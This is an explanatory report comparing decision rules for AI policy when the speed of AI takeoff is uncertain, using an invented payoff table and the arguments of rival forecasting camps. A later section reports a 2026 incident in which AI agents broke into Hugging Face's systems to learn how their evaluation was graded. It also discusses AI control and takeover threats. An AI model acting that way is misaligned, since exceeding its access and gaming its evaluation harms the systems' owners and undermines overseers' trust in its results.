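# Decision rules for AI policy when the speed of AI takeoff is deeply uncertain

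## The policy problem and a table for comparing decision rules

Governments have to set policy for artificial intelligence (AI) without knowing how quickly it will change the world. AI may spread over decades, as electricity did, giving lawmakers time to notice and fix problems. Or AI systems may take over the work of building better AI systems, and improve too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. A policy that suits slow change can be disastrous if change is fast, and one strict enough for fast change forgoes large benefits if change turns out to be slow. Philosophers, economists and policy analysts have proposed several rules for choosing under this kind of uncertainty. The rules conflict, and the easiest way to see where and why is to apply them all to one small problem.

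### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It is fast if it takes months or a few years, and slow if it takes decades. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project expect a fast takeoff. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slow takeoff. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

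A fast takeoff would come from recursive self-improvement. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a sequence in which AI automates most of the work of building AI, the resulting feedback loop quickly produces systems far more capable than any person, and those systems transform the world soon afterwards, whereas electricity took decades to do so. Sceptics such as Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubt the feedback loop itself.

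Writers use "slow" to mean different things, which causes confusion. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) takes the classic definition of takeoff speed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who measures the time from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as able as a person across the board) to superintelligence. Cotra finds both endpoints hard to pin down and proposes a measure based on physical technology. It assumes that AI can do all the intellectual work of the people who now improve batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. Takeoff speed is then the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that those fields would make in one calendar year. On the classic fast view, AI spends some months improving itself, after which centuries' worth of technology arrives in months, weeks or days. On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI must first automate the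 physical industry it depends on, and the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only research that goes modestly faster or keeps its old pace. Under the definitions given earlier in this report, a takeoff that Cotra calls slow will usually count as fast, and the future the sceptics expect counts as slow.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, depicts a fast takeoff in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in one year (Lifland and Kokotajlo, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

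Speed matters to a government mainly because a faster takeoff leaves less time to correct mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would compress decades of technological development into years or months, and would force hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. A law that takes two years to pass and two more to amend can work in a thirty-year takeoff, but in a one-year takeoff it is useless unless it is already in force, and the government could not amend it in time.

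### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Which decision rule makes sense depends on what kind of ignorance the government faces. The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), where he used "risk" only for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed, either by calculation or from past records. An insurer cannot tell whether a particular building will burn, but it can estimate from records of many buildings how many will.

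Knight uses "uncertainty" for cases where no group of similar cases exists. His example is a manufacturer considering a large investment in expanding his factory. The manufacturer can calculate costs and guess at sales, but the decision is so unlike any other that nobody could collect enough similar ones to say how often such judgements turn out wrong.

Knight thought people could still use something like probabilities despite this. The manufacturer forms an opinion of his chances and acts on it, and over a lifetime of such decisions good and bad luck will to some extent cancel. Knight made an exception for a decision on which a person's whole fortune, or life, depends. This exception is a problem for AI policy, because a catastrophic takeoff would leave no later decisions to balance the loss.

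Deep uncertainty goes further. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research organisation RAND, define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- the model of how the driving forces and the outcomes hang together
- the probabilities of the key variables in that model
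- how to value the outcomes

Their worked example is sustainable development over the twenty-first century. They scored strategies on four measures, since people who care most about prosperity in rich countries and people who care most about the environment may rank the same futures differently. Knight's manufacturer faces less uncertainty, because he knows that he wants a profit even though he lacks a probability.

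Mistaking deep uncertainty for the milder kinds can be expensive. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Channel Tunnel between England and France, which opened in 1994. Most of the traffic forecasts left out competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry operators. Twenty years after opening, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than predicted. More accurate probabilities for the variables in those forecasts would not have helped much, because the forecasts left out the variables that mattered.

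The speed of takeoff is deeply uncertain on all three of Lempert's counts, starting with the model. The AI developer Anthropic has charted how far AI has automated its research and development. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated these figures and projected that AI would be able to replace the best researchers in late 2027. In September 2026, Narayanan denied that an Anthropic chart showed an intelligence explosion to be anywhere close, since automating tasks need not speed up progress. These are different theories of what the data are evidence for, and a compromise between them may make no sense. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that a middle ground between its view and that of *AI 2027* is hard to find.

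The probabilities are not firm either, even within one camp. In August 2026, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI progress would reach at least 1.7 times its historical pace by November. In November, the group concluded from estimates by the AI evaluation organisation METR that AI was already speeding up progress by that much. Its members now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

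People who agree on every forecast could still disagree about values. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid AI progress to bring both medical advances that greatly lengthen healthy life and new weapons of mass destruction. People could differ on how many years of delay to the medicine they would accept for a given reduction in the danger.

### Options, states, payoffs and dominance

Decision theorists write a choice as a grid. Each row is an option, and each column is a state, a way the world may turn out that the decision-maker does not control. Each cell holds a payoff, a number for how good or bad the result is. In the roulette example from Helgeson's *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018), the options are the bets and the states are the slots where the ball can land.

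Sometimes the table alone is enough to choose between options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. For example, if two umbrellas have the same weight and price but one leaks, they are equally good in sunshine and the sound one is better in rain, so a buyer can choose without checking the forecast. Dominance would be ideal for deep uncertainty because it requires no probabilities, but it often doesn't apply.

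Dominance rarely settles a policy choice. Carrying an umbrella is useful in rain and a nuisance in sunshine, so neither carrying it nor leaving it at home dominates. Most policy choices are similar, because protection costs something and the government pays for it even in the states where nobody turns out to need it. Dominated options do come up in politics, but they tend to be dropped early, and the remaining options each do best in some state.

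Helgeson mentions the standard advice that the states in a decision table should not depend on the acts, either causally or in their probabilities. If takeoff speed means how fast AI actually develops, it breaks this rule, because a government can change it by halting development. We can avoid this by treating the state as a fact about the technology, namely how long AI *would* take to go from human level to far beyond it if developers pressed ahead.

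The number of columns matters too. Helgeson describes a simplified study of Boston's water supply, in which engineers asked what changes in rainfall and temperature would push the reservoirs below 95% reliability. This reduces an endless range of possible climates to two states, "too dry" and "wet enough", so climate scientists have only one boundary to worry about. But "too dry" covers both slight and severe shortages, and no single number fits both. A "fast takeoff" column has the same weakness, since it groups a three-month takeoff with a three-year one.

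### The table and its three policies

The numbers in this table are invented. They estimate nothing, and both camps would dispute them.

| Policy | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Fast takeoff where restriction backfires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resilience-first | 100 | −1000 | −500 |
| Hedged | 90 | −350 | −600 |
| Strict restriction | 20 | −300 | −1200 |

Zero represents the world roughly as it is, positive numbers represent net benefit, and negative numbers represent net harm. The unit has no meaning outside the table.

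Under the resilience-first policy, powerful AI is widely available. Anyone may build it and publish its weights, the learned numbers that let other people run and alter a copy. The government focuses on defences, such as faster repair of software flaws, or stockpiles and early-warning systems against engineered diseases.

The hedged policy keeps all of that and adds reporting duties, outside audits and emergency powers that the government holds in reserve until it sees a warning sign. Several proposals from 2026 show what these additions might look like. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose what they use their computing power for and that an independent auditor verify it. In its sample disclosure, 64% goes to making models more capable and 19% to serving customers. The hedged policy leaves out the other half of Larsen and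 Dean's plan, which restricts companies by shifting computing power away from capability research under a 15% cap. They estimate that this cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls for independent reviewers embedded at the developers. On emergency powers, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) points to June 2026, when the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days. Rasser wants an option between that and inaction.

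Strict restriction, the table's third row, is a full halt to frontier training, under which nobody may train a model more capable than the best that already exist. Lifland and colleagues advocate something close to this, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. One milder version is "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, defines it as moderating when AI above a specified capability level gets built in a given jurisdiction. The piece was prompted by an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

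The first two columns show the basic conflict, which is that the best policy for a slow takeoff is the worst for a fast one. If takeoff is slow, resilience-first does best, audits and reports slightly reduce the benefits of AI, and a halt gives up most of them. If takeoff is fast, the wide availability of AI under resilience-first ends in catastrophe, and the other two policies limit the damage without preventing it. Even the halt scores −300, on the assumption that some developers evade it and that it delays the underlying problem without solving it. Someone on Narayanan and Kapoor's side might object that −1000 greatly overstates the danger of openness. Someone at the AI Futures Project might reply that −1000 is far too small a loss for human extinction, or that audits would come too late to hold the loss at −350.

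No policy dominates another here. Resilience-first beats both rivals in a slow takeoff and loses to both in a fast one. The hedged policy beats the halt by 70 points in a slow takeoff and trails it by 50 in a fast one. Adding a third column cannot change this, because in every pair each policy is already better than the other somewhere. Dominance would rule out a fourth policy such as requiring reports that nobody reads. With payoffs of 95, −1000 and −500, that policy does worse than resilience-first in a slow takeoff and never does better.

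The third column is there because a restriction can backfire, making the catastrophe more likely or worse. A halt that exempts a single national project could concentrate power in one developer, and MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the dangers they want governments to prepare for. Companies or states might continue in secret, where no outsider would notice a warning sign. Safety researchers would lose the chance to study more advanced models before someone less careful built them. A rival country could also pull ahead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) considers this last objection for China and argues that the US has room to slow down, because its real advantage is having about nine times the computing power, not a few months' lead in research. If Parrack is right, China is less likely to pull ahead than it seems, but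 the advantage in computing power would not prevent secret projects.

This column describes a world in which restriction would backfire if a government tried it, so the other policies need payoffs there too. The payoffs reflect the assumption that the main dangers in such a world are concentration and secrecy. Wide access counters both, so resilience-first scores −500 there, compared with −1000 in an ordinary fast takeoff. The hedged policy does somewhat worse than resilience-first because the government may end up using the powers it holds in reserve.

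The comparison uses only the first two columns until a question about backfire calls for the third.

Putting one number in each cell drastically simplifies deep uncertainty. It assumes away all disagreement about how to value the outcomes, leaves the probabilities open, and represents one dispute about the causal model, whether restriction works, as a column. The advantage is that every rule is applied to the same payoffs, so if two rules pick different policies, the difference must come from the rules or from the probabilities used with them.

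### The five rules

A decision rule is a method for comparing the options in a grid and determining which is best. Rules differ in how much information they require. Orthodox decision theory, as Helgeson explains, needs a definite probability for every state and payoffs whose sizes mean something. A rule that looks only at each option's worst result needs no probabilities. Five approaches are in play:

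- Maximising expected value: multiply each of an option's payoffs by the probability of its state, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total.
- Maximin: pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
- Minimax regret: pick the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap, in a given state, between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in that state.
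- Robust decision-making: test policies against many simulated futures and look for those that do acceptably well in most of them.
- The precautionary principle: a family of principles on which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious harm, or is itself a reason to take it.

Only the first three are decision rules in the strict sense. Helgeson remarks that applied methods for deep uncertainty, including robust decision-making, often have no discernible decision rule. Robust decision-making consists largely of deciding which options and states belong in the table. The precautionary principle has versions of very different strength, and only some of them select a row of the table.

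## The argument from unequal costs of error and the case for resilience

A government that does not know how fast AI will develop can make two kinds of mistake. It can prepare for a fast takeoff that never comes, or it can leave society unprepared for one that does. The asymmetric-cost argument is that leaving society unprepared would cost far more than preparing needlessly, so a government in doubt should prepare. Written out, it goes like this:

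1. Nobody can rule out a fast takeoff.
2. A fast takeoff that caught society unprepared would be catastrophic and irreversible.
3. Preparing for a fast takeoff that never came would cost little, and the government could undo it.
4. Preparation works, in that it makes the catastrophe less likely or less severe.
5. So governments should prepare for a fast takeoff.

The argument is attractive under deep uncertainty because it seems to work without a forecast. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely can still accept all four premises.

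Critics have attacked each premise. Some doubt that the bare possibility in premise 1 should guide policy, because they consider the risk speculative or deny that anyone can put a meaningful probability on AI catastrophe. Others object that relying on this possibility is a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss dictates an absurd choice. People who expect small accidents to give warning before large ones reject premise 2. Critics of premise 3 object that restrictions could forgo large benefits, and that a state may have no right to limit freedom based on a belief that reasonable people reject. People who expect restrictions to backfire reject premise 4.

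The argument also depends heavily on what "prepare" means. On the invented payoffs in the table, a government that moves from the resilience-first policy to the hedged one loses 10 points if takeoff is slow and gains 650 if it is fast. Moving from resilience-first straight to a halt loses 80 and gains 700. But a government that has already hedged would lose another 70 points in a slow takeoff by moving to a halt, and would gain only 50 in a fast one. The argument therefore supports audits and reserve powers much better than it supports a halt, and a case for a halt needs to compare it with hedging as well as with doing nothing. If restriction backfires, premise 4 fails, and the halt does 700 points worse than resilience-first.

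### The asymmetry in official texts

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which 96 independent experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described governments as facing an "evidence dilemma". The report warned that acting early, on limited evidence, might waste effort on measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. But waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk, for instance if AI capabilities leap suddenly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage in full.

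*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the latest edition, keeps the dilemma but describes it more evenly. Acting too early can entrench interventions that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious harm. Entrenchment is a problem for premise 3 because an unnecessary rule does little harm if it lapses after a year, but may be very hard to undo once it has an agency to enforce it and companies that profit from it.

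Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. The report warns that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harm. It says that experts disagree about how likely this is, but that California must develop an approach to governance nonetheless. It also warns, according to *Time* magazine as excerpted in Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*, that the cost of inaction could be "extremely high" and that the opportunity to set up effective governance may not stay open indefinitely.

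Bommasani and colleagues also answer the objection that governments should wait until they can observe the harm. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive damage. This example shows that policymakers can sometimes rely on prediction alone, but not that predictions about AI are as reliable. Physicists had a well-tested theory of what a bomb would do, whereas Bommasani and colleagues call the science of AI immature. Perhaps for this reason, they recommend policies that generate evidence, such as transparency requirements, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They take no position on any particular bill.

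The asymmetric-cost argument applies most easily to these measures, because they cost little and would still have some use if takeoff were slow. It is harder to decide what to do about measures that would help in one future and do damage in the other.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

The policy chapter of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, begins with that question. If future AI is a superintelligence that might escape control, the natural defence is nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open model weights, so that governments have only a handful of companies to monitor. If AI is a normal technology, the main danger comes from people who use it for terrorism, to undermine democracy or, most commonly, for business practices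 that widen inequality. The defence is then to stop power from concentrating, which often means making powerful AI more widely available, and each defence increases the danger that the other is meant to reduce.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that compromise is unlikely to work. Some measures, such as transparency, reduce risk in either future, so they require no compromise. The others reduce risk in one future but increase it in the other, and a half-measure could fail in both. For example, requiring licences from only some developers could concentrate the market and still not contain a superintelligence.

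Most of the hedged policy in the table avoids the sort of compromise Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, because its reporting duties and audits are transparency measures. Its emergency powers are more contentious, but even these are closer to their position than they first appear. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote open models cautiously for now, and to get better at changing course if AI develops differently from what they expect. Changing course presumably requires some power in reserve.

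A weakness of their advice is that open release cannot be undone. They say that nobody can control the further spread of a model once its weights are public, so a government that changes course can only stop future releases. In the asymmetric-cost argument, irreversibility is a reason to restrict, and it applies to this part of their own programme.

They argue against nonproliferation mainly by disputing premise 4. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, they argue, and the cost of training is insignificant for states and rich organisations. As costs fall, enforcement would have to become increasingly draconian. Even successful enforcement would create single points of failure. In the 2000s, worms spread across the world's computers because so many of them ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one dominant AI model could similarly expose every product built on it.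 A society that had relied on keeping models secret would also be poorly prepared if someone leaked the weights.

The AI Futures Project disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a point-by-point reply. The project is surprised by the claim that a government would be better able to respond to shocks once AI has spread beyond anyone's control. It asks whether a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on foreign terrorist groups after a large attack would rather deal with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The project also denies wanting to ban open models while leaving corporate AI alone. It expects corporate models to become dangerous long before open ones do, and it favors limits on companies and agreements between states, which it thinks would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control.

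The banking example shows that central control makes it easier to impose a decision quickly. But Narayanan and Kapoor are worried about shocks that disable the centre or come from it, and a system with many independent parts copes better with those. The two sides disagree partly about which kind of shock AI will bring.

Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience instead of nonproliferation. They take the concept from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who define it as a system's capacity to deal with harm. A resilient society acts before harm occurs to limit the damage from events that nobody foresaw. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and expect three of the groups to help whatever AI turns out to be.

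Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is the poor record of predictions about AI's social effects. In their September 2025 guide, they point out that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which did not happen, while AI companions and chatbots that feed users' delusions surprised most observers. They add that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, forecast the technology itself remarkably well in 2021 but was mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has conceded. A government that puts all its effort into preventing one predicted harm will probably have chosen the wrong one. But resilience helps only with shocks that leave a society able to recover, and if premise 2 is true, a fast takeoff might not be one of them.

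They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. There is very little research on how criminals and terrorists actually use AI, and the main public database of AI incidents draws on news reports, so it only includes incidents that journalists covered. Governments could pay for better monitoring and for joint studies by researchers who disagree. They could also count the evidence a policy would produce among its costs and benefits. This could favour either open or closed models, because outside researchers can study open models more easily, while a company can more easily monitor how people use a closed one.

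### Is catastrophic AI risk "speculative"?

Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems do enormous harm by pursuing goals that nobody intended, as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They use "speculative" in a specific sense that depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. In early 2025, astronomers estimated that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true figure was either 0% or 100%, and the estimate reflected only the limits of the astronomers' measurements. Further measurements settled the matter. But if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, that figure mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation probably won't resolve the uncertainty.

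Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when people are uncertain whether the true risk is zero and research could settle the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, though the asteroid was. Misalignment counts as speculative because the case for it rests on assumptions that may be false. One is that people would give great power to a system that takes commands too literally. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a robot that ignored traffic laws because someone asked it to fetch paperclips quickly would soon be withdrawn for repairs, long before anybody trusted it with anything important.

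The AI Futures Project replies that the category is incoherent. Someone with complete foreknowledge would put the risk of nuclear war at either 0% or 100%, just as with the asteroid. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for one before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. A single unknown fact could be decisive for nuclear war, such as whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon, or for AI, such as whether future systems will behave like agents. The group accepts that AI is the harder case but considers the difference one of degree. It adds that some risks Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously, such as the erosion of social trust, would fail their own test.

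The objection rules out a sharp line between two kinds of risk, but it is still useful to distinguish questions that can be answered before a decision is due from those that can't. Astronomers knew exactly what to measure and had seven years before the possible impact. Researchers have no equivalent measurement for misalignment, and in a fast takeoff they might have no time to make one.

The distinction helps a government judge when research is worth funding, but it gives no reason to treat the risk as small in the meantime. A 2% chance of being hit by an asteroid is equally alarming whether it reflects poor telescopes or real randomness. So calling a risk speculative does not refute premise 1. At most, it supports doing research before imposing restrictions, if the research can finish in time.

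The AI Futures Project's second reply is that ignoring speculative risks would be a disastrous mistake even if the category made sense, though it acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly recommend ignoring them. Its example is a column about COVID-19 from 3 March 2020, in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought. "Growthers" extrapolated the spread of the virus in Wuhan and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" accepted the growth curves but considered the worst outcomes unlikely, because the world does not usually change very fast. Cowen did not know which school was right, though his worries were growing. The AI Futures Project argues that governments already knew enough to act, because a virulent pathogen had escaped containment in a world connected by trade and travel, and that they should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for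 certainty.

One case in which worriers were right is little evidence of how often they are right. The AI Futures Project raises this objection itself and mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. It replies that it asks only for the best available judgement, and objects only to the idea that people who are very uncertain should act as if they were certain of safety. That is reasonable, but much weaker than the claim the COVID story suggests. Measuring how far to trust alarms in general would require collecting comparable alarms, including the forgotten ones, and counting how many came true.

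How much the count matters depends on how much harm a false alarm does. On the table's figures, the gain from one true alarm would offset the losses from 65 false ones under the hedged policy, but from fewer than nine under a halt. Even a poor record of alarms could therefore justify audits and reporting, while a halt would need a far better record. The comparison with COVID also calls for caution, because in March 2020 both schools accepted the same case counts and argued about whether the trend would continue, whereas people in the AI debate disagree about whether the trends on the chart measure the danger at all.

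The two sides also disagree about how early to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have planned for factories but not for electricity or computers. The AI Futures Project replies that people wish earlier generations had tackled problems such as antibiotic resistance and the housing shortage in big cities. It concedes that the further off a risk is, the less likely today's measures are to help. Antibiotic resistance has a known remedy, so we can learn little from that example about preparing for a technology that nobody can yet describe.

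### What the two camps agreed on

In November 2025, members of the two camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It began with a workshop that July, where some of them spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

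Each side made a concession about what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, equally well but faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* team agreed that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They expect that until then, whenever AI automates one part of research, some other part will hold up the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all, and their framework would have failed. They don't expect this, because they think strong AGI would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. But the essay also quotes their earlier admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

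The two camps therefore largely agree on premise 1, as neither claims it can rule out a fast takeoff. They disagree about how much weight the possibility deserves and about what preparation costs and achieves.

The authors agreed on a substantial list of policies:

- Governments and companies should invest in alignment research but should not rely on alignment as the last line of defence. People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly.
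- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during and after training, and the law should better protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
- Governments should build up enough technical expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
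- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn to use it.
- Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

This list includes most of what the hedged policy adds to resilience-first. The exception is the emergency powers, on which the essay takes no position. It also takes no position on open model weights or pauses, where the two defences conflict. The agreement shows that much useful preparation is uncontroversial, but it does not resolve the dilemma that Narayanan and Kapoor described.

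All the authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast failed within a year, at least for mathematics and theoretical computer science. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a single model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* describes how, in the same month, an internal Claude model working with no human input found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems.

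Another forecast, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, is no longer shared. When the essay appeared, the three *AI 2027* authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The AI Futures Project now thinks AI of this kind may well arrive before 2028.

Because both camps signed the forecast about science, its failure doesn't by itself favour either theory. Computers can check a proof, so mathematics doesn't need the slow real-world feedback on which Narayanan and Kapoor base their case. But the failure does show that even the more cautious forecasts both camps could agree on were not cautious enough, and a government that had planned around 2029 would have been unprepared. The policies have held up better, since they were chosen to make sense whatever happened.

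### The argument after the incidents of 2026

In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents gained internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded in an evaluation. The incident caused little damage, and people on each side took it as support for what they already recommended.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow down. His version of the asymmetry includes harms on both sides, since not building AI forgoes its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian states, while building it too fast is reckless. He changed his mind about speed because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because he feared that a swarm more capable than OpenAI's but with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet within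 6 to 12 months. He thinks the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gained even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability, and developers spent that time on alignment.

Amodei also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, just as experiments on bacteria would teach them little about human psychology. If he is right, premise 4 can be false one year and true a few years later, and a government that slows development too early may use up its political support before the extra time would be useful.

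Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

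Critics attacked Amodei's proposals from two directions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's interests don't make his premises false, but they give governments a reason to ask who would bear the cost in premise 3, since a slowdown that preserves the current ranking hurts the leader much less than everyone else.

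Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the proposals far too weak. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe thing is to stop the car. He first wrote that Amodei would slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving future ones. Häggström suggests, as an optimistic assumption, that dangerous capabilities might be six model generations away, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

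The arithmetic counts against Anthropic's offer, though Anthropic calls the offer only a small first step. The metaphor also relies on two disputed premises, that a driver who stops in fog loses almost nothing and that stopping is certainly safer. Amodei rejects both in the case of AI, because he thinks stopping would give up enormous benefits and let authoritarian states develop powerful AI first.

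In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) interpret the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security failure. They argue that known methods for controlling AI agents, which OpenAI did not use, would have prevented it. They want the law to make companies clearly liable for what their agents do. They also call for investment in control research, in turning that research into usable tools, and in getting companies to adopt the tools. They would address specific risks one by one, including biological and military uses, with cyberattacks the most urgent. They even adopt the language of pacing, saying that standards for how AI companies govern themselves should be a key way to pace the frontier.

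They admit that their original essay paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, was too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI would improve at cybersecurity. These concessions are significant because their case for resilience relied on the idea that risks arise mostly when people deploy AI, which gives institutions time to respond. But they also think the incidents support their view that problems become visible early. The agents were bad at hiding their tracks, and they became notorious while still far from able to do serious harm. If that pattern continues, premise 2 is too pessimistic, since society will get warnings it can survive. Amodei would reply that a warning is useful only if there is time to act on it before the next, more capable swarm.

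In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in November. They favour a broad portfolio of defences centred on resilience, the most neglected one, and plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement for early warning of it. They accept that slowing change can give people valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself, as they think it has for people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that does not depend on keeping such models scarce. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wants a pause and thinks governments still have a chance to stop the most dangerous models from being built.

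## Maximising expected value when the probabilities are disputed

As a formula, an option's expected value (EV) is:

EV = (probability of state 1 × payoff in state 1) + (probability of state 2 × payoff in state 2) + …

On the first two columns of the table, a single number decides the choice. Let *p* be the probability that takeoff is fast, so that 1 − *p* is the probability that it is slow. Then:

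- Resilience-first: 100(1 − *p*) − 1000*p* = 100 − 1100*p*
- Hedged: 90(1 − *p*) − 350*p* = 90 − 440*p*
- Strict restriction: 20(1 − *p*) − 300*p* = 20 − 320*p*

A government should switch policies where the two highest lines cross. Resilience-first and the hedge tie when 100 − 1100*p* = 90 − 440*p*, so *p* = 1/66, or about 1.5%. The hedge and the halt tie when 90 − 440*p* = 20 − 320*p*, so *p* = 7/12, or about 58%. (Resilience-first and the halt tie at about 10%, but the hedge beats both there.) Resilience-first therefore has the highest expected value below 1.5%, the hedge between 1.5% and 58%, and the halt above 58%.

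| Policy | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resilience-first | 89 | −10 | −560 |
| Hedged | 85.6 | 46 | −174 |
| Strict restriction | 16.8 | −12 | −172 |

Hedging maximises expected value across a wide middle band of probabilities, so governments with very different estimates of *p* can still agree on policy. A government that puts *p* at 3% and one that puts it at 50% should both hedge.

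The thresholds are only as reliable as the payoffs, though. Each threshold equals the payoff the stricter policy loses in a slow takeoff, divided by that loss plus the payoff it gains in a fast one. For the move from resilience-first to the hedge, that is 10/(10 + 650), or about 1.5%. If resilience-first scored −10,000 in a fast takeoff instead of −1000, the threshold would drop to 0.1%, and if it scored −450, the threshold would rise to 9%.

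### Does a government need a probability at all?

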